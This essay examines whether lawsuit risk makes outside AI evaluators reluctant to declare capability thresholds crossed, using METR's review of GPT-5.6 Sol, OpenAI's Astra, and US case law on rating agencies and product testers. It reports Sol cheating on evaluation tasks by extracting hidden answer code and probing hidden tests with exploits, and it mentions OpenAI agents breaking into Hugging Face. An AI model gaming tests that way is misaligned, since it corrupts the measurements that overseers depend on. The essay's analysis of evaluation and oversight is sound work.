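# Unequal lawsuit risk and AI evaluators' reluctance to declare a capability threshold crossed

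## What the evaluator decides and the two ways to be wrong

An external evaluator of artificial intelligence is a person or body outside the company that built a model, who tests the model or reviews the company's safety evidence and then reports a conclusion. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for laws on outside checks, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. They include METR, which measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what those systems can do in biology. The companies that evaluators examine, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop "frontier" models, the most capable of their day.

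An evaluator can wrongly report that a model has crossed a capability threshold (a false alarm) or that it hasn't (a false all-clear), and the two mistakes may carry different risks of being sued. A developer that loses months of sales to a false alarm is rich, has lawyers, and knows who raised it. The people harmed by a false all-clear are scattered, and many will never learn that an evaluator examined the model. One argument holds that this difference in who can sue pushes evaluators towards the all-clear. Anyone who writes liability terms for evaluators, in a statute or a contract, needs to know whether that argument is right.

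### What crossing a threshold sets off

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers safeguards, a delay or a pause when a model reaches it. Thresholds are set by law or in a developer's framework, a published document in which the developer commits to test for such levels and act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer's own staff first test whether the model has crossed a threshold, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. The developer may therefore still release a model that has crossed a threshold, but the crossing brings extra work and restrictions.

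OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. It meets the second if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened", because neither condition is a test score.

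### From test results to a report

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. The report is unusually open about how METR got from its data to its verdict (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the model and to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR then ran its standard set of software tasks to calculate the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes successfully half the time.

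METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
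|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to infer that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and it believed that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI Self-Improvement in OpenAI's framework.

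That conclusion may well be correct. But the headline measurement varied by a factor of more than twenty depending on a scoring choice, and the conclusion rested on an inference from other evidence, some of it the developer's own. Another careful evaluator with the same data could have said only "we cannot tell". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model did not reach even the High level in AI Self-Improvement. METR had given its opinion only on the Critical level.

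METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review was about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### False alarms and missed crossings

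Below, "declare" means to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and "clear" means to report that it has not. A false alarm occurs when an evaluator declares a crossing that has not happened, and a missed crossing occurs when an evaluator clears a model that has crossed the threshold.

The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, and Astra gives some idea of how large that loss can be. After concluding that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks and limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. Had the finding been wrong, most of that would have been waste. Users lose something too, since security teams who wanted the model for defence have to wait. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and Axios' *OpenAI to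 limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this could stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. But users' losses are spread thinly over many customers, while the developer's loss is large and falls on one company.

After a missed crossing, the model goes into use, inside or outside the company, without the protections that its abilities call for. California law indicates the scale of harm that legislators have in mind. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* summarises the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or of causing $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or the activity of an autonomous system. Nobody can identify those people beforehand. The developer may also face financial liability, so it has its own reason to want accurate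 findings. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, though the suit does not allege that any evaluator missed a crossing.

When the evidence is uncertain, an evaluator who can't get better evidence can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The evaluator's cut-off probability is how likely a crossing must seem before the evaluator declares it. Raising the cut-off leads to fewer false alarms but more missed crossings, and lowering it does the reverse. The claim about lawsuits is that they raise the cut-off.

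### Who makes the call today

A developer can act on a suspected capability before testing confirms it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In later testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber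 level, and two days later it released the model with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

Outside evaluators mostly supply evidence and opinions for decisions of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for them: checking the developer's tests and reasoning, testing the model with their own methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. It adds that their work complements internal safety processes and does not replace them. Evaluators often work fast. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release and got four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days.

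Evaluators do sometimes disagree with developers in public. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). METR did not declare that a threshold had been crossed, but it was willing to publish an unwelcome finding.

As long as the developer has the final say, it can overrule an outside evaluator's false alarm, and the damage is mostly to the developer's reputation. The more binding the evaluator's finding is, the more a false alarm harms the developer, and the more reason the developer has to sue.

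### Why outside findings are gaining weight

Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to the law firm Cooley. The auditor reports on whether the developer complied with its duties concerning its framework, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit assesses compliance rather than a particular model, but the framework must define and assess thresholds of catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking whether the developer followed it will probably have to consider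 whether the developer applied its thresholds properly. Cooley also warns that audit findings may become evidence in litigation.

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of approved outside assessors of AI, which the law calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom then shortened the timetable by executive order, requiring the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

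The same order asked a group of experts whether the state should go on to require outside auditors inside the laboratories. Their report, published on 18 November, recommended that California require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters adds that they want the state to license IVOs, with power to revoke the licences, and to consider assigning evaluators to developers itself instead of letting developers hire them. They would also let officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. These are only recommendations, and legislators cannot propose new bills until 7 December. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that also has a clause on immunity for assessors, would write testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson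 Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the heads of several developers pledged to embed evaluators, letting them work inside their companies with access like an employee's. More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking for full editorial control and a ban on any payment that depends on the findings. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

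OpenAI signed the first agreements under its pledge on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Some researchers said that the access fell well short of what OpenAI had promised in September. According to the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The four organisations will mainly examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards. By OpenAI's description, none of them is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also raises the concern that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

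### The argument in five premises

The full argument that unequal lawsuit risk makes evaluators reluctant to declare a threshold crossed has five premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the other four.

1. The finding leaves room for judgment.
2. A false alarm hurts one rich party, the developer, which holds a contract with the evaluator.
3. A missed crossing hurts many people whom nobody can identify in advance.
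4. Evaluators respond to the costs that they themselves expect to bear.
5. So evaluators lean towards clearing models.

The first looks solid for cases like Sol but weaker for cases like Astra, where the model had built working attacks in front of the testers. Evidence that strong leaves the evaluator little room for judgment, so fear of a lawsuit can have little effect on the decision.

The second does not require a fee. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, yet its non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI enforceable rights. If California assigned evaluators itself, the developer might no longer choose its evaluator, but it would have just as much money. The third does not hold for every kind of harm. A cyberattack can have a single corporate victim with its own lawyers, as Hugging Face was, even if no one could have named that victim beforehand.

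The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The relevant cost is the evaluator's exposure, meaning the chance of a lawsuit over an error multiplied by the cost of defence, settlement or judgment. An evaluator might ignore a small exposure, or might care more about its reputation for getting things right. It might also clear a model for fear of losing access to the next one. That would look the same from outside, but changing liability law would not fix it. An evaluator could also act on the bias in the fifth premise without giving a false all-clear, by narrowing the question it answers or by reporting test scores and leaving the verdict to the developer. The following sections examine each premise, starting with who could sue.

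## Listing who can sue the evaluator, and for what

The developer is the obvious plaintiff after a false alarm, and under American law it could sue for breach of contract, professional negligence, breach of confidentiality, defamation or product disparagement, and interference with its business. Courts worked out most of the relevant rules in suits against credit rating agencies and product testers, which have published unfavorable findings about rich companies for much longer than AI evaluators have. Few of the suits described below ended in damages. Defamation and disparagement claims sound the most threatening but are hard to win. The developer's best claim is probably breach of confidentiality.

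### Defamation and product disparagement

A company can sue an evaluator for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages its reputation, and for product disparagement over one that damages sales of its product. The evaluator usually answers both claims by saying that its finding was an opinion. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), a media defendant is liable for a statement on a matter of public concern only if the statement is provably false. The Court did not decide whether this rule covers speakers outside the media, though an evaluator that publishes its reports closely resembles a rating agency.

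A Colorado school district sued the rating agency Moody's and lost. In 1993 the district hired two of Moody's competitors to rate a bond issue. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's, which the district had neither paid nor briefed, published an article calling the outlook on the district's debt negative. Buyers cancelled orders, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost it $769,000. The district claimed that Moody's was punishing it for hiring competitors. Judge Henry (1999), in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc*, took these allegations as true, as a court must at that stage, and still upheld the dismissal. He reasoned that creditworthiness depends on many factors, and that two analysts can weigh them differently without either relying on a wrong fact.

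Much of what an evaluator decides about a threshold seems hard to check, such as whether a model's targets were "hardened" enough to count, but someone can check how many test tasks the model completed. Henry warned that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it if parts of it are materially false. He also cited a ruling that a broadcaster's remark that a product "didn't work" was specific enough to prove true or false. A developer's lawyers would therefore do better to attack the evaluator's numbers than its verdict.

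Courts have also protected opinions whose factual basis the speaker disclosed. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol does well by this standard because it set out three ways of scoring the model's cheating and the very different result of each. But evaluators often can't disclose everything. When a developer makes an evaluator redact evidence, the published conclusion implies facts that readers can't see, and the law protects that kind of opinion less. A contract that lets the developer redact evidence should probably also bar it from suing over a conclusion that the redacted evidence supported.

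The opinion defence weakens the argument about unequal lawsuit risk. That argument depends on close cases, where the evaluator has enough room for judgment that fear of a lawsuit might sway its finding. But the same room for judgment makes the finding an opinion, so a developer that sued over it would have one of its worst chances of winning.

If the opinion defence fails, a large developer probably still has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A public figure must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and in *Compuware* the parties agreed that a publicly held corporation is a public figure.

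Compuware was a software company that Moody's had charged $225,000 for credit ratings. In 2002 Moody's cut its rating to junk, partly because Compuware had fallen out with IBM, a major partner and customer. Compuware had $270 million in cash and had drawn nothing from its credit line. It sued in January 2003, alleging that Moody's had left out favourable facts, used analysts with a conflict of interest, and failed to investigate the IBM dispute. Judge Batchelder (2007), in *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc*, held that none of this amounted to actual malice, because the test was whether Moody's had in fact seriously doubted what it published, not whether a prudent publisher would have checked more.

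Sending Compuware a draft helped Moody's. Compuware requested only one factual correction, the removal of "Tivoli" from IBM's name, and Moody's made it. The trial judge also treated Compuware's review of the draft as consent to publication, but the appeals court rejected that. Letting a developer check a report before publication can appear to threaten the evaluator's independence, and sometimes does, but it also gives the evaluator good evidence of honesty if the developer later sues.

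A low cut-off probability for declaring a crossing can make it easier for a developer to argue actual malice. Suppose an evaluator considers a missed crossing so much worse than a false alarm that it declares a crossing whenever one seems at least 30% likely. At 30%, it believes the model has probably not crossed. If its report then states flatly that the model has crossed, the developer can argue that the evaluator published something it seriously doubted. Careful wording should remove most of this risk. An evaluator that writes "we put the chance of a crossing at about 30%, which is enough for us to declare one" has stated its belief accurately, so the developer can't use its doubts as evidence of actual malice.

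Actual malice is less certain to apply to product disparagement. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives legal support to journalists, noted that the Supreme Court never directly faced the question in a suit by the loudspeaker maker Bose, because Bose did not contest the standard on appeal. A federal appeals court later declined to address the question in a suit by Suzuki.

### Contract, negligence and confidentiality

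A client can also sue a professional for careless work. For negligence, the developer would have to prove that the evaluator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. For breach of contract, it would have to prove a broken promise, and the law of some states implies a promise to do the work competently. Compuware relied on that implied promise, but Batchelder and one colleague held that it had to prove actual malice for this claim too, because its real complaint was that a published opinion had hurt its reputation. Batchelder suspected that Compuware would not have complained if an equally poor investigation had produced a glowing rating. AI developers presumably would not complain in that situation either, which is much of the reason to expect lawsuits to push evaluators toward favorable findings.

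The third judge on the panel, Rogers, dissented on the contract claim. He considered the majority's rule unprecedented apart from one bankruptcy court decision. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the rule, and the majority kept it narrow. Moody's had promised only to form an opinion and publish it. If Moody's had broken an *express* term, Compuware would not have needed to prove malice.

That exception matters to anyone drafting an evaluator's contract. If the contract promises particular tests, a number of hours of expert work, or a procedure for correcting errors, the developer can sue for breach without raising the law of opinion. Detailed promises may well improve evaluations, but they also give an unhappy developer more to sue over, so the contract should state which promises carry damages.

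An evaluator usually promises confidentiality expressly, and truth is no defence to breaking that promise. The developer has to show that the evaluator agreed to keep something secret and disclosed it anyway, and, if it wants damages, that it suffered a loss. The First Amendment gives the evaluator limited help. In Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, after which he lost his job. A developer may not need to wait for publication if its contract lets it block conclusions beforehand, as METR's agreement with OpenAI did. It could use such a right against an accurate declaration that a model had crossed a threshold as well as against a false alarm, but it would seldom have a reason to use it against an evaluator that cleared the model.

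Developers can also write terms for people who never negotiate with them. In 2023 X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the social network X, for collecting data in breach of the network's terms of service. X claimed millions of dollars in lost advertising but did not sue for defamation. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. He held that X could not avoid the requirements of defamation law by using a contract claim to recover losses caused by the group's published criticism. X appealed. The reasoning resembles that of *Compuware*, and it would help an evaluator who tested a public model in breach of the developer's terms. It would help less if the developer's loss came from the disclosure of a secret.

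Contracts can also protect evaluators. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, for instance to the fee for the work. METR takes no payment, so its cap would have to be a fixed sum or a complete waiver. A cap binds only the people who agreed to it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the general duty to avoid causing physical harm does not come from a contract, and that a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. The paper is about developers, but the same point would apply to a duty that an evaluator owed to strangers. A cap in the evaluator's contract therefore reduces what it could owe for a false alarm, but not what it could owe strangers for a missed crossing.

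### Interference with business

A developer might instead claim that the evaluator interfered with its customers or contracts. It would have to prove that the interference was intentional and, in the words of Colorado law, "improper". The school district argued that Moody's met that test because it had acted out of revenge. Judge Henry held that a bad motive does not make a protected opinion improper, and he rejected an antitrust claim on similar grounds.

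Antitrust law is still dangerous for an evaluator with ties to the developer's rivals. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people acting in its name issued an inaccurate safety report that undermined a competitor's product. The AI field is small, and experts move between developers and evaluators, so an evaluator should keep people with a stake in one developer from working on findings about another.

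### The cost of winning

Evaluators still have reason to fear lawsuits they would win, because defending them is expensive. Moody's won against the school district without a trial, but the case lasted from 1995 until the appeal ended in 1999. Compuware's suit lasted more than four years and reached discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

Product testers have fared worse. In 1970 the magazine Consumer Reports wrote that the sound from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander around the room. After a trial without a jury, a judge found that one statement in the article was false and published with actual malice. The damages were $115,296 plus interest, according to the appeals court in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc*. That court reversed the award, and in 1984 the Supreme Court refused to restore it, as NZPA-Reuter's *Libel decision affirms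 freedom of press* reported. The magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, had spent years fighting over a sum that would hardly have covered its legal fees. The case did help later defendants, because appeals courts must now examine the evidence of actual malice themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge, as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc. (1984)* explains.

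Suzuki's suit was much bigger. In 1988 Consumer Reports warned that the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, rolled over too easily, and sales fell 73% the next year. Suzuki sued in 1996, when the magazine repeated the charge in an anniversary issue. A trial judge dismissed the suit in May 2000 and an appeals court revived it in June 2002, according to the Reporters Committee's timeline. In May 2003 the full appeals court narrowly refused to reconsider that decision.

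Judge Kozinski dissented from that vote, joined by ten colleagues. He pointed out that the article ran to some 6,500 words and explained its tests in detail. If that much candour could not keep the publisher from a trial, he wrote, "this is the death of consumer ratings", as quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court permits disparagement suit against Consumer Reports* (2003). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, leaving it to go to trial, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court denies review of Suzuki v. Consumers Union* (2003). An evaluator therefore cannot count on disclosure alone to end a suit early.

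By 1999, before any trial, Consumers Union had spent $10 million or more on the suits by the carmakers Suzuki and Isuzu, and the two companies together had spent over $25 million, according to unnamed insiders in the Los Angeles Times article *Bruising Tests Await Consumer Reports in Court*. A later opinion piece in the same newspaper, *Muzzle on Public Debate* (1999), attributes the whole $10 million to the Isuzu suit, so it is uncertain how much Consumers Union spent on each. It also reports that Isuzu hoped, in internal memos, that its lawsuit would help "shut up" Consumers Union. Suzuki's lawyer denied any intimidation and pointed out that the company had waited eight years to sue.

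The case settled in July 2004. Consumers Union said that it had paid nothing and retracted nothing. It agreed to a statement that it had never meant to imply that the Samurai "easily rolls over in routine driving conditions", which a Suzuki executive called "a huge issue for us", according to *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case* (Los Angeles Times). In *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press), a lawyer whose organisation had supported Suzuki in court said that libel plaintiffs very often care more about a statement that clears their name than about money. A developer might likewise want a signed clarification from an evaluator that has too little money to be worth suing for damages.

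The cheapest protection is a law that ends weak suits early. Many US states have "anti-SLAPP" statutes, which target "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or suits that punish people for speaking on public matters. Under California's statute, the defendant can ask the court to strike a claim that arises from protected speech. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, and if it fails, it normally pays the defendant's legal fees. *Sharper Image Loses Suit Over Panned Product* (Overlawyered, 2004) reports that a federal judge used the statute to throw out a suit by the retailer Sharper Image over poor reviews of its air purifier, in which Consumers Union was again the defendant. But protection varies by state, there is no federal anti-SLAPP statute, and some federal appeals courts will not apply the state ones.

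Consumers Union fought these cases and kept publishing harsh reviews, which is mild evidence against the idea that lawsuits silence evaluators. But it had a large readership to support it and could test products bought in ordinary shops, and few AI evaluators have either advantage.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest statement of this fear in AI. It says an auditor might fear being sued by a company that contests good-faith results after they cause a backlash against its products or a fall in its share price. It adds that auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and could face liability out of proportion to their fees and their contribution to the harm. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could be defendants in such a suit, though it notes that not every author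 endorses every claim.

The passage describes a hypothetical lawsuit and cites no case of a developer suing an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also expect that auditors may decline work on the riskiest systems, whereas the fifth premise has them taking the work and leaning towards clearing. The two responses could be equally bad for the public, since the most dangerous models would get less honest scrutiny either way. A refusal is easier to see, though counting findings would miss it.

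### Claims by outsiders who lost money

People harmed when an evaluator misses a threshold crossing usually have no contract with the evaluator, so they must first persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care. Courts have been unwilling to find such a duty where the loss is purely financial.

The leading case is Ultramares v. Touche, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. An accounting firm certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to lenders and others. A lender that relied on one lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that accountants could be liable to such a lender for fraud but not for mere negligence, because a single slip could otherwise expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of.

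Many states now take a somewhat wider view, based on section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law. Someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable to the limited group of people they intend to guide, or know their client intends to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. California's Supreme Court adopted roughly this rule for auditors in Bily v. Arthur Young (1992), a suit by investors in a failed computer company. The court reasoned that the client prepares the accounts and the auditor only checks them, so full liability to outsiders would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. It also reasoned that investors could protect themselves in other ways.

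An AI evaluator would make much the same argument, since the developer builds the model and decides what to do with it. If the evaluator publishes its finding to the general public, an investor will struggle to show that they were among a limited group of intended readers. An insurer has a much better claim if the evaluator knows that the developer will give that particular insurer the report to obtain a policy.

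Under the last part of section 552, the liability of someone with a public duty to supply information extends to everyone the duty exists to protect, for losses in the transactions it covers. A law that requires evaluators to report on thresholds for the public's benefit could therefore widen their liability by accident. It is unclear whether a court would read Illinois's audit law that way, but a drafter could avoid the question by stating who may sue.

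NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a larger report, whether AI auditors should be liable "as public fiduciaries" as well as to their clients. It left the question open. In its comments to the agency, The Future Society opposed shifting all liability onto auditors, who may not be able to audit for novel risks. It preferred to share liability among auditors, developers and the businesses that deploy AI.

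### Claims over bodily harm

Courts are more generous to people who suffer physical injury. Section 324A of the same Restatement covers anyone who performs a service for a client, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. When the provider is careless and physical harm follows, an injured third party can sue if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty the client owed to the third party, or if someone relied on the service. A test of whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon looks very much like such a service.

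Reliance is probably the easiest of these to argue. The developer can say that it released the model because the evaluator had cleared it. Today the evaluator can reply that its work only supplemented the developer's own tests, but that reply gets weaker as laws give outside findings more weight. A binding finding therefore raises the evaluator's risk of being sued over a missed crossing as well as over a false alarm, and nobody can say in advance which risk will grow faster.

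In a smaller case, Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval, slipped on a vinyl floor and hurt herself. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the publisher had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and to encourage people to buy them. An evaluator with no commercial interest in the model's sales could distinguish itself from Hearst more easily than a company that sells safety certificates for developers to advertise.

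To prove carelessness, an injured person would compare the evaluator's work with the standards of its field. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. SecureBio had only a few days with Astra, far less time than the evaluators' own voluntary standard envisages. If a rushed evaluation cleared a model that later helped kill people, the plaintiffs would cite the timetable early in their complaint. The evaluator's best protection is to state in its report what it had no time to test.

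The victim must also prove causation, which can be hard. Someone whose bank login was stolen, for example, may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### How often injured people sue

The best data on how rarely careless work leads to a claim come from medicine. Localio and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 1991) matched more than 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

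Studdert and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise with records from Utah and Colorado in 1992, and found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue. Of the 18 patients in their sample who did sue, 14 had no negligent injury that the reviewers could find, so many of the doctors sued had apparently done nothing wrong. Reviewers can misjudge a case from its records, so the finding about those 14 patients is less certain than the 97% figure.

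These patients at least knew which hospital had treated them. A victim of an AI system might have to discover that a model was involved, then which model, and then that an evaluator had cleared it, which suggests that the rate of claims against evaluators would be below 2%. But a single missed crossing could injure thousands of people, and a disaster on that scale would attract more investigators, journalists and lawyers than one botched operation does. The rate per victim matters less to the evaluator than the chance that somebody sues, and after a famous disaster that chance may be quite high.

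### Whether the victims are really diffuse

Contrary to the argument about unequal lawsuit risk, many potential plaintiffs in a case over a missed crossing are neither scattered nor unable to act. Investors in a developer could lose billions after a disaster. A hacked company such as Hugging Face can sue for itself, and an insurer that pays the company's losses can usually take over its right to sue.

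But rich and organised plaintiffs have also lost on legal grounds. After the financial crisis of 2008, Ohio pension funds sued Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch over $457 million in alleged losses on 308 mortgage-backed securities, most or all of which the agencies had presumably rated too generously. The funds' position was close to that of an investor who relied on an evaluator's all-clear. According to the law firm Orrick, they claimed negligent misrepresentation and breaches of state securities law, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit in December 2012. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Securities Suit Against Ratings Agencies* reports that the court would not hold the agencies liable for the sale of the securities, in part because their fees did not depend on it.

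A hacked company might have the same difficulty. Section 324A covers physical harm to people and property, and a court may treat stolen data or lost business as purely financial. People with bodily injuries therefore have the strongest legal claims, but often the least money to pursue them. A company that can afford a long suit may be unable to show that the evaluator owed it a duty. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should make developers liable for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If courts agreed, plaintiffs would have a reason to ask for a similar extension to evaluators.

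Ordinary people can also organise when they all know what harmed them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and collapsed after regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. Thousands of women then sued TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had certified PIP's quality system under European rules. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. A court in Toulon found against TÜV in 2013, an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2015, France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018, and a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021. In a separate ruling in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 20,000 women €3,000 each in provisional compensation, about €60 million in total. Germany's highest civil court, however, rejected one woman's claim the same year.

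The PIP case is probably the closest precedent for a suit over a missed crossing, and it counts against the claim that victims can't sue. The women had medical records that identified the implant, and PIP could no longer pay them, so the certifier was the obvious company to sue. Victims of a cyberattack that used several models would find it harder to sue an evaluator. If one known model caused a catastrophe that bankrupted its developer, the situation would be much closer to the PIP case.

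### What a small evaluator can lose

Most AI evaluators, unlike TÜV Rheinland, could not pay a large judgment, and this limits how much lawsuits can influence them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a developer can pay only what it has, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. This limit applies more strongly to evaluators. If an evaluator has $20 million in assets and insurance combined, a missed crossing that causes $20 million of damage could bankrupt it, and one that causes $20 billion could do no more than that.

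The same limit applies to a false alarm, so a developer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delay and still recover at most $20 million. Harm beyond that limit, from either kind of error, doesn't affect the evaluator's finances. The chance of a suit and the cost of defending it matter more, and these give the developer an advantage because it can sue as soon as the evaluator declares a crossing, even if it only wants a clarification or a warning to others. Lawsuits over a missed crossing may take years to arrive or never come.

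The table roughly ranks these claims. The last column is a judgment based on the cases above, since there is no record of what such suits would cost an AI evaluator.

| Claimant | Claim | Main obstacle | Likely cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defamation or product disparagement | The finding is an opinion; a large developer probably has to prove actual malice | Damages unlikely; defence could cost millions if the suit survives early motions |
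| Developer | Negligence, or breach of an implied promise of competence | Some courts require actual malice; the contract may cap damages | Similar to defamation, but less with a cap |
| Developer | Breach of confidentiality or another express term | Few, if the breach is clear; truth is no defence | A blocked report, damages, or both |
| Developer | Interference with business | Usually fails if the finding is a protected opinion | Adds little to a defamation suit |
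| Investors and insurers | Negligent misrepresentation | No duty unless the evaluator knew that they would rely on the finding | Very large claims, but a good chance of early dismissal |
| Hacked company, or its insurer | Negligence | The loss may count as purely financial | Costly defence; outcome uncertain |
| People with bodily injuries | Negligent performance of a protective service | Tracing the harm to the model and the evaluator | Usually nothing; after a disaster, possibly everything the evaluator has |

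## Calculating how far the exposure moves the decision

Suppose an evaluator cares only about what lawsuits over its report will cost it. No real evaluator is like that, but the assumption lets us calculate how far unequal exposure alone would move the decision.

After its tests, the evaluator assigns a probability p to the AI model having crossed the capability threshold. The evaluator's lawsuit exposure is F for a false alarm and M for a missed crossing. For now, we assume that correct reports cost it nothing.

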